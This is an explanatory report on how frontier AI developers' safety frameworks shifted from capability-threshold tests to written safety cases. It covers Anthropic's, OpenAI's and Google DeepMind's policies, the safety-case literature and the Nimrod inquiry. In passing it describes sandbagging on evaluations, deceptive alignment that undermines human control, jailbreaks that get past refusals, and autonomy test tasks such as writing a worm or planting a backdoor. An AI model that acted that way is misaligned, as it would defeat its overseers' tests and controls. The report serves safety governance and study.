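# From Capability Threshold Tests to Written Risk Arguments at Frontier AI Developers

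## Frameworks built on capability thresholds, 2023 to mid-2024

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. In 2023 and 2024, three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) published safety frameworks, which are public statements of how a company will assess and limit the risk of the most severe harms its future models might cause.

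"Severe" has a fairly definite meaning in this field. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) addresses events that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that would not have happened without the model. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. It might automate so much AI research that capabilities grow faster than anyone can prepare for. Or it might pursue goals its developer did not intend, which is called misalignment, and do harm without any malicious person directing it.

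Specialist teams inside each company carry out the assessments. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) names three. The Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science team developed threat models (accounts of who might do harm, by what steps, and what an AI model would add) and built tests with the staff who fine-tune models. The Alignment Stress Testing team was assigned to challenge its colleagues' conclusions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a Preparedness team runs the tests and reports monthly to a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. The chief executive or a delegate then makes a decision, which the board can overrule.

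One example can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose a company is training a model with extensive knowledge of microbiology. The company's framework sets a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are required, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. A team runs evaluations, which are tests of dangerous ability, to see how close the model is to the threshold. The team must also work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, because a model that does badly on a careless prompt may do well with a careful prompt, tools, or extra training. If the model still falls clearly short of the threshold, the team has a rule-out.

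If it does not, the company needs safeguards against misuse, such as filters, access limits and closing abusive accounts. It also needs security evidence about whether outsiders could steal or tamper with the model weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards.) For dangers that come from the model itself, the company needs alignment evidence about whether the model tends to pursue goals its developer did not intend. Any risk that remains after this work is called residual risk.

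In 2023 nearly all the attention went to the first step of that process, testing whether a model was near the threshold. As long as tests could show that a model was far below it, nobody had to argue about how well the filters worked or how much residual risk was tolerable.

### The if-then design

The design owes most to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI systems and is now called METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a developer should decide in advance: which observed abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections its current models need, how it will catch early warnings, whether it is prepared to pause if protections lag behind, and how outsiders can tell that it kept its commitments.

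Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, later set it out more plainly in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development if necessary. His example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are needed because users in 2024 could "jailbreak" most models with patterns of dialogue that got around their training to refuse, and a thief with the weights could remove that training altogether.

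Such a rule appealed partly because people could agree on it while disagreeing about how near the danger was. Those who thought it imminent would expect the rule to require strong protections soon, while those who thought it remote would expect it to require little more than a round of tests.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which was for models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but too little or too unreliable to be of much use to someone with a search engine. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed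 early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level came with containment measures, which addressed the risk of merely possessing the model, and deployment measures, which addressed its use by customers or Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3, the containment measures required security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. The deployment measures required, among other things, that world-class experts spend at least dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from the protected product, and fail.

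Anthropic's framework counted a model as dangerous if further training at under 1 per cent of the original cost could make it so. That much training would easily undo a model's training to refuse, so refusals could not lower the level it was assigned. Anthropic judged a model's danger against a world with textbooks and search engines but without rival AI systems because, it wrote, another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

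It also set out the response to an alarm. If the security measures for the next level were ready, staff would put them in place and continue training. If not, they would stop training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, the company would have to replace the test and update the policy before resuming. Training would have to wait longer if the model really was close to the next level, because the company would first have to define that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold for that level, the company would lock down the weights at once and senior staff would consider deleting them.

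OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) followed on 18 December 2023. It used a scorecard instead of a single scale, grading models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. In the weapons category, a model graded low is about as useful as a textbook, and one graded medium gives real help to experts. A model is graded high if it lets an expert develop a novel threat, or lets someone with an introductory biology course create a threat of any kind. One way for a model to reach critical is to let anyone create a known threat.

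Every category gets two scores. For the pre-mitigation score, testers evaluate the most dangerous version of the model they can make, fine-tuned for the misuse in question and without protections. They then repeat the evaluations with protections on to get the post-mitigation score. OpenAI would deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below, and would continue developing only those at high or below. A pre-mitigation score of high or above required tighter security, regardless of the post-mitigation score.

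If a model scores high on weapons with its protections off, but refusals and filters bring the score down to medium, OpenAI may release it once the stronger security is in place. If the score stays at high with the protections on, the company may keep working on the model but may not deploy it. At the critical level, OpenAI also asked for dependable evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would not start critical-risk tasks without explicit instruction, but it did not describe what evidence would be enough.

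Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 1.0 (17 May 2024) was the loosest of the three. The company identified the main paths by which a model could cause a disaster, then the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow each path. It called each set a Critical Capability Level and defined seven, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One was the ability to enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Another was the ability to accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

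The framework also contained a scale of security measures and a scale of deployment measures. One level of the deployment scale was for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But Google DeepMind had not yet connected these scales to the seven capability levels. Instead, the company would write a response plan once a model set off a warning. If the protections were not ready, it would pause work or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. It left protection against misaligned AI to future versions and hoped to have the whole framework running by early 2025.

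### Testing intervals and the sixfold buffer

Because training continues after a test, a model that lacks an ability in one test may gain it well before the next. The frameworks dealt with this by tying tests to growth in effective compute. Anthropic defined this as roughly the amount of computing needed to train a model of the same quality without any improvement in training methods. A better algorithm therefore counts as more compute, even if the hardware is the same.

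| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4x | 2x | 6x (an aim) |
| Time between tests | 3 months | As often as needed | 3 months of fine-tuning (an aim) |
| Allowance for growth before the next test | Buffer of about 6x | Forecasts of coming risk | Buffer to last until the next test |
| If protections are late | Pause training | No deployment above medium, no development above high | Pause, or add protocols such as sharper tests |

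Anthropic's numbers are the clearest example of the reasoning. If a dangerous ability would appear in a model at 600 units of effective compute, a sixfold buffer means that testers design their evaluation to trigger at 100 units. A model at 90 units would not trigger it. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, at 360 units, and that model would trigger the evaluation while still well short of 600.

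The same holds wherever the test happens to fall. Write $T$ for the effective compute at which the danger arrives and $C$ for the effective compute of a model that has just come through without an alarm. Then $C < T/6$, so at the next test the model has at most $4C < \frac{2}{3}T$. Even in the worst case, effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 before the danger arrives, and Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could go on while the evaluators, who might need weeks, did their work. A clear result was therefore a statement about future models too. It covered everything the company would train until the next scheduled test. (The documents can confuse a newcomer on this point, since a model "passes" a dangerous-capability test by succeeding at the dangerous tasks.)

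By the same arithmetic, a sixfold interval like Google DeepMind's needs a buffer of at least six, and a buffer of exactly six leaves no time to run the tests. In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought the interval too wide and pointed out that a wider interval makes a company depend more on its theory that abilities grow smoothly with compute. He also doubted that OpenAI would keep to its much stricter interval of one test per doubling. By outside estimates, that could mean as many as eight evaluations between GPT-4 and its successor, each with a pause in training. Eight doublings is a 256-fold increase, which Anthropic's rule would cover with four tests and Google DeepMind's with about three.

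The calendar rule existed because fine-tuning or better tools can improve a finished model without any more large-scale training. The scheme's weak point was the alarm. Setting it at a sixth of the dangerous level requires knowing what test score a model with a sixth of the necessary compute would get. That takes both a test that tracks the danger and a reliable curve from compute to score, and nobody had either.

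### From a threshold in words to a score on a test

The companies' thresholds for biological weapons each depend on an adverb. Anthropic's requires that the model "substantially" increase risk, OpenAI's that it give "meaningfully" improved assistance, and Google DeepMind's that it be capable of "significantly" enabling a non-expert. No test measures these adverbs, so an evaluation team has to pick something it can measure and argue that it corresponds to the threshold.

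Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer shows how far practical tests are from the ideal experiment. That experiment would give determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and access to the model, then measure whether they could make and release a real weapon more often than a control group without the model. Since no one can run that experiment, a team could set people analogous laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive. It could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn which steps people get stuck on, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. Or it could quiz the model on biology and chemistry, as most of the tests in use in 2024 did.

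A question-and-answer test can help rule out a dangerous capability, but it cannot establish that a model has one. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through a weapons project, so a model that does poorly on the questions is very unlikely to manage the project. A model that scores well may know the textbook material and still be unable to help a novice whose culture has just died. This limitation did little harm in 2023 and early 2024, because models did poorly enough on many of the tests for the capability to be ruled out.

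A low score can understate a model's capabilities if the elicitation was weak. Anthropic conceded in its May 2024 reflections that it could not guarantee it was drawing out every relevant ability, and that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it. Memorisation causes the opposite error, because a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

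Anthropic defined one of its thresholds, the one for autonomous replication, with a number, but that number depended on a good deal of judgment. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a competent specialist about two to eight hours. The model had to set up a counterfeit of Anthropic's own service that steals customers' access keys, write a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent to undefended machines, plant a backdoor in an open-source model, break into a database, and add a feature to a piece of web software. It would get ten tries at each task, with roughly $1,000 of computing per try, and would pass the task if it succeeded once. The model would reach the threshold if it passed half the tasks, which meant at least three of the five.

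Anthropic deliberately made the one-in-ten rule easy to pass. A model that succeeds on a given try with probability $p$ succeeds at least once in ten independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$. This is about 65% for $p = 10\%$ and about 40% for $p = 5\%$. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably make an occasional success dependable with little further work, and that a warning sign should err on the side of coming early.

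The five tasks and the threshold of half were still judgment calls. It isn't obvious that adding a feature to web software has much to do with surviving on the open internet, and a model might fail all five tasks but survive there some other way. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them. It had published no test for misuse, only a plan to develop one, and it acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer". OpenAI likewise described its risk levels as speculative.

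So these frameworks involved judgment from the start. The if-then design moved much of it earlier, to when a team picks its tests and cut-offs, before it knows how the next model will score and before a launch date depends on the answer. Anthropic wrote that it specified results in advance because doing so helps a company resist production pressure, though it may lead to "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds".

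### What the design offered

The first benefit these frameworks offered was advance notice. A company that forecasts when its models will reach a threshold can work out when its safeguards must be ready. OpenAI planned an internal "preparedness roadmap" for this purpose, since hardening security takes a long time. Anthropic also promised internal forecasts before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board.

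The policy could also help inside the company, because a security team that wants engineers to change how they work has much more leverage if the next model cannot ship without the change. Anthropic called this an "internal forcing function" in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), which announced a later rewrite of the policy. There is some evidence that it worked. By May 2024 around 8 per cent of Anthropic's employees were in security-adjacent jobs, and the company said that the policy's threat models and targets had been especially valuable in setting the security team's priorities. Karnofsky, who went on to work on the policy at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks for the uses that worried it most. He was less sure about security, where he suspected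 that the focus on protecting weights had drawn effort away from duller, more general improvements. Anthropic and Karnofsky both have a stake in the policy, but his mixed verdict on security makes their accounts more credible.

Finally, if a company had said which test it would run, when, and what it would do at which score, a journalist or regulator could check whether it did. METR wanted this to grow into audits and regulation, and said that voluntary policies were no substitute for either. The companies only partly provided for such checks. OpenAI promised that qualified independent third parties would audit its scorecard, at intervals set by its own advisory group. Anthropic promised to publish evaluation results where possible, named a Responsible Scaling Officer to report each quarter on how well the company was complying, and required its board to approve any change to the policy.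 It postponed external audits of its safety measures until ASL-4. Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve third parties.

None of this was an unconditional promise to stop. METR had suggested that a developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptably high, had exhausted other remedies, and told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. In a 2026 post, Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the idea as he understood it, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving many readers the impression that it was.

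### Early criticism

Within weeks, the whole approach drew criticism for being too soft. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) argued that the policies lacked core components of ordinary risk management and allowed companies to oversell and underdeliver.

The most careful criticism of the thresholds came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and praised much of the policy, especially the commitment to pause. But it argued that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had "significantly" raised the risk of misuse, so no outsider could verify whether it had.

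They also argued that the thresholds were too high. For accidents that kill a thousand people or more, the maximum risk that regulators in other industries have tolerated ranges from about one in 10,000 a year, a figure the British safety regulator once used and later tightened, down to one in 10 billion. Anthropic had tentatively said that a model might reach ASL-4 when AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. One published estimate puts the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster on that scale, without AI, at over 1 per cent. If the risk from AI has to match that before the threshold applies, it will already be one in 100 a year, a hundred times the highest of those regulatory limits. The threshold also rises with the risk from other sources, so if that risk reached 10 per cent, the risk from AI would have to rise with it before ASL-4 took effect.

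The point about a moving threshold seems right, but the hundredfold gap is less well supported. Crossing a capability threshold triggers safeguards, so the risk before they are counted differs from the risk that the company proposes to leave the public with. Anderson-Samways and colleagues knowingly applied their figures to risk before mitigation, which is a strict way to use them. Their proposed threshold in absolute probability would also have required companies to say whether a model adds one chance in 10,000 of catastrophe, and no evaluation in 2024 came close to supporting such a figure. They granted that very low probabilities are hard to measure and suggested keeping qualitative thresholds as well. Their other main proposal, that outside auditors verify the results of individual evaluations, starting at ASL-3, was easier to carry out.

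Mowshowitz had a similar reaction to Google DeepMind's levels. A model at the lowest autonomy level could already acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI would class that capability as critical, the point at which development stops. Whether Google DeepMind's first level is too high depends on what the company does before a model reaches it. Mowshowitz's sharper criticism was that the framework contained mitigation levels but no plan for when to use them. He also passed on another reviewer's observation that the word "commit" appears nowhere in the framework.

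### Anthropic's first year under its own policy

Anthropic was the first to report how the rules had worked in practice. In October 2024 it reviewed its compliance and published the failures in what is now its running log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and the company then lengthened the interval to six months so that a deadline would not force rushed work. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others it considered better, without the policy update that the old text arguably required. Neither lapse looks dangerous, but precise rules make such lapses easy to detect, since anyone with the dates can see that a deadline was missed.

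The other two concern the substance of the tests. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester has the model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester samples several answers and keeps the best. Both were standard by then, and any competent misuser would have tried them. Anthropic believed that the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and said that an internal report had disclosed the gaps. Still, ruling out a capability depends on the claim that the testers tried hard to elicit it, and these testers had skipped some easy techniques.

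The last shortfall concerned the sixfold buffer. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the evaluations "were not explicitly designed" to establish it. The company explained that its techniques could not confidently predict a buffer, and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It judged the danger minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, which may well have been true of the 2024 models. But the buffer allowed a result below the threshold to cover the months until the next test. Without a measured buffer, the assurance that a model would stay below the threshold rested on the staff's informed opinion. Unlike the missed deadline, which an outsider could have noticed, this shortfall was something only Anthropic was in a position to know about.

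Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. Version 2.0, released with the review and described in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took a more flexible approach to assessing risk. Anthropic said that its procedures for judging capabilities and safeguards were "inspired by safety case methodologies".

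## Safety cases enter the frameworks, late 2024 to spring 2025

Safety cases, the method Anthropic named, come from industries in which one failure can kill many people, such as aviation, nuclear power and the railways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which requires evidence to support the argument and a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate that a design was safe by showing that it followed a set of rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) attributes declining confidence in that approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because following rules gave companies little reason to think through everything that might go wrong with their own systems. A safety case requires the company itself to argue that its system is safe, and the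 reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways must approve a safety case before they grant a licence. There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and such evidence would be difficult to collect, but most practitioners think safety cases work.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim, that the system is safe enough, and specifies which version of the system the claim covers, who can use it and how, and how long the claim should hold. Because this claim is too broad to test, the writer breaks it into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it, such as a test result, a proof, a development log or an expert's opinion.

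The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of step. In decomposition, the writer splits a claim into parts, for instance by arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack because it poses none by any of three routes. This only follows if there is no fourth route, so the writer has to claim that too. In substitution, the writer replaces an untestable claim with a testable one. For example, the writer might argue that a model is bad at finding security flaws because it failed a set of exercises in finding them. This only follows if the exercises resemble real software.

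A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undercut a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, the testers might have given up on the exercises too early. Writers list defeaters so that reviewers can see where the argument is most likely to fail. Many also draw the argument as a flow chart, with the evidence at the bottom and the main claim at the top.

### A small case for a model that knows biology

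Suppose a company wants to offer a model with extensive knowledge of microbiology to anyone with an online account, for one year, while keeping the weights on its own servers. The top claim in its safety case is that this will not unacceptably increase the risk of a biological attack that kills thousands of people.

The safety case begins with the claim that, without any protections, the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen but could not help an expert team design a worse one. The evidence comes from tests on a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and from trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. A state with its own weapons laboratory would therefore gain little from the model, so the rest of the case can concentrate on individuals and small groups.

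The safeguard claim is that these people cannot get enough help through the service to matter, because the model refuses, filters catch what the refusals miss, and staff close suspicious accounts. To support this claim, the company can report how long hired experts spent trying to get past the protections, what share of dangerous test requests the filters caught, and how quickly staff fixed a newly discovered jailbreak.

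The weight-security claim is that the same people could not steal the model. The evidence comes from audits, access records and staged break-ins. The company needs this claim because its safeguards apply only to the model on its own service.

These claims support the top claim only if an attacker must either use the public service or steal a copy of the model. An obvious defeater is that an employee might have access to a version without filters. The company has to answer it, perhaps with controls on its own staff, or admit that the case does not cover insiders. Other defeaters affect only one claim each. The novices in the trial may have been less determined than a terrorist would be, and the hired experts may have missed a jailbreak that one of a million users will find.

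Writing the argument down also shows how a change in one claim affects the others. If a later test shows that the model can help an expert team after all, states have a reason to steal it, and the same security that was good enough against criminals no longer is. If the company could show that the model gave novices no useful help, it would hardly need the other two claims. The 2023 frameworks had relied on companies being able to show this.

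### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. It compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

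An inability argument holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if its developer gave away the weights and removed every restriction. The developer has to defend several premises that test reports had mostly left unstated. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, must have found the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe and designed tasks that a model would have to complete before it could be used in any of those ways. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning must have brought out what the model can do. The model must also stay just as incapable for as long as people use it, and the red team must be roughly as inventive as the real attackers.

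Clymer and colleagues thought the last premise was hard to defend, because no red team will find the best scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). They suggested that developers leave a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the tasks. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same purpose.

A control argument holds that a model with dangerous abilities cannot cause a catastrophe because of the restrictions around it. Trustworthiness arguments rely instead on how the model behaves. But good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations or to rare inputs that no tester tried, and a model might behave well only until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling out this last possibility would take fundamental research. Deference, the most remote of the four, means accepting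 the judgement of AI advisers that have proved at least as reliable as human experts. The biology case above combines a control argument, based on filters and account closures, with a trustworthiness argument based on refusals.

The paper lists sixteen example arguments and rates them for practicality, for the most confidence they could give, and for whether they would still work on very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Tests of dangerous capability rate well on practicality and confidence but badly for very powerful systems, because a model that could do half the cognitive work of a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Clymer and colleagues therefore expected developers to move from arguments based on inability to ones based on control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference. Buhl and colleagues pointed out that by the time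 developers depended on the later arguments, the models would be more dangerous and the methods would not have been tested in the real world.

### From a policy to a case for one model

Buhl and colleagues also described how a safety case, which is an argument about one model, relates to a safety framework, which is a policy for all of a company's models. A company that shows a model is below every capability threshold has shown that it followed its policy. To make a safety case, it would also have to show that models below those thresholds are safe enough to release, which means defending the policy itself. The first frameworks contained little of that defense.

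The paper presents safety cases as a way to make frameworks more flexible. When nobody can specify the right protections in advance, a company can promise an outcome, such as safeguards that prevent unacceptable risk, and then argue for each model that it has kept that promise. The paper also describes the disadvantages of safety cases as a tool for regulators, compared with fixed rules. Rules are usually public and short, and it is fairly clear whether a company has followed them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and assessing it depends so much on the reviewer's judgment that a poor one may sometimes pass.

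Buhl and colleagues nevertheless thought that safety cases suited frontier AI, because its developers are few, wealthy, and know far more about their models than any regulator does, and because its practices go out of date quickly. They suggested turning the practices that worked into fixed rules for models behind the frontier.

In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. Their template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Since nobody can write tests for an unknown kind of attack, the argument about novel attacks relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the case, and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. They list two defeaters for this argument, that the harm might spread faster than anyone could respond and that a company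 has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then picks exercises that require the same skills, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only internet search. If the AI model scores below the apprentices, the developer can claim that it does not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

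The developer must also show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities. In the most demanding version, testers keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain and the model no longer fails for trivial reasons. They must also consider sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's first compliance review found that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In a case built on this template, that gap would have appeared as a claim without adequate evidence.

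Developers need only test the "easiest" risk models, since an AI model that cannot support a simple attack is unlikely to support a sophisticated one. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the same tasks are difficult for AI models and people. Some of the defeaters are uncomfortable for a company to write down, such as the possibility that its evaluators chose tasks the model does badly on, or that a state might have private fine-tuning data the evaluators lack. At two points the template assumes, without evidence, that its list of possible problems is complete. Such gaps probably exist in any assessment of this kind, but the format at least makes them easy to find.

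### Lessons from the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Leaking fuel had come into contact with a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The aircraft's safety case had not identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved treated the work as paperwork because they already assumed that the aircraft was safe after thirty years of flying.

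Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, gave a fuller account of what had gone wrong. The military had left the safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod took no part, and few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, with 40 per cent of the risks still not properly dealt with, including the fatal one. Military safety cases in general, he said, were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and sat on shelves once finished. He also warned that an impressive diagram can create false confidence. Still, he called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to reform them.

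Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised the method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She was concerned about confirmation bias, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may leave out whole threats. A reviewer who sees the system through their argument may not notice what is missing. Peter Ladkin asked on the System Safety Mailing List in 2014 why, if the bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from it. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected some of the objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but took confirmation bias seriously.

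AI developers seem more exposed to it than most. They write the safety case for a product they want to sell, often under a launch deadline, and each earlier model that caused no catastrophe makes it easier to assume the next one is safe.

The main reply from AI researchers was to have someone argue against the safety case. Haddon-Cave had wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on managing risk. Clymer and colleagues went further and proposed a separate risk case, written by outside experts who try to show that the system is dangerous. The decision-maker would read both documents, as in a trial. Regulators would fund the experts so that both cases received equal effort. Auditors would keep checking after release and withdraw approval if the argument failed.

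Explicit defeaters are an easier remedy. They make a known weakness harder to overlook, but the same people usually write both the claims and the defeaters, and they cannot list a threat they have not thought of. Independent reviewers can identify such threats if they have the expertise, the time and access to the evidence. Buhl and colleagues described the need for a capable review body as a core lesson from the older industries, and advised companies to assign the writing, reviewing and stress-testing of a case to different parts of the organisation.

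### Anthropic's reports and the affirmative case

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, records the changes. An AI Safety Level (ASL) now meant a set of protections rather than a class of model. Capability thresholds still determined when a model needed stronger protections. One threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed the ASL-3 protections.

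Anthropic changed how it would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. It would write a Capability Report arguing that the model was still far enough away, instead of running tests it had specified in advance. The report had to make a compelling case that the company had identified the most likely and most serious threats, give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker could not draw out much more, and forecast informally how results might improve before the next round. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science could not support a precise figure. It also explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

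Without that argument, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This default kept an if-then rule in place even without a decisive test, and it put the burden of proof on the developer, as the older industries do.

Anthropic would then argue in a Safeguards Report that the ASL-3 protections were good enough. It dropped its 2023 minimum of dozens of hours of expert testing per topic and instead had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to fix the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark for this testing, because the right pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor use and respond to jailbreaks. That reason is sound, since a jailbreak matters less if staff close it within an hour, but outsiders could not tell from the policy what result would count as a failure.

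The move towards written argument went furthest for misalignment. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that could greatly advance AI research, and version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, split it in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at Anthropic. Such a model needed ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would cover capabilities, alignment evidence, monitoring and other safeguards, and the overall reasoning. Anthropic set no tests or standard of proof for this case. The company did not have to write one while it could show that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which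 it accepted as enough to rule out AI R&D-4.

Version 2.1 also dropped the promise to define evaluations for the next safety level before reaching the current one, because dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed the security claim by no longer requiring ASL-3 security to withstand "sophisticated insiders", a category that covered any employee who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

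### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in its first framework but did not say when it would need one. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, tied them to its capability thresholds for misuse. Early-warning tests still had alert thresholds, and the Critical Capability Levels still determined when the company had to act. Once a model reached a misuse level, staff would develop safeguards and write a safety case that considered the likelihood and severity of misuse. The company would make the model generally available only after a corporate governance body had found the case adequate, and it would update the case after release. Protection of the model weights still worked more like a rule, with a recommended security level for each misuse threshold.

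The framework also covered deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The company expected developers to make a safety case arguing either that a model was incapable of seriously undermining control or that automated monitoring of its reasoning would catch any attempt to do so. If neither argument worked, the model would count as having reached the higher of two thresholds. Google DeepMind did not yet have a mitigation for that threshold.

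Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, acknowledged that its new reports paralleled Anthropic's. OpenAI kept the High and Critical thresholds and dropped the two lower grades. Automated tests still had preset scores indicating that a model might have crossed a threshold. But the results went into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group would reach a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

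For a model that reached High, staff would write a Safeguards Report setting out how severe harm could come about, which protections addressed each path, how well they worked, and what risk remained. The report replaced the post-mitigation score. OpenAI now called rerunning capability tests on a model with its protections in place a flawed approach, and with reason, since a model trained to refuse will score badly even if a determined user could get past the refusals.

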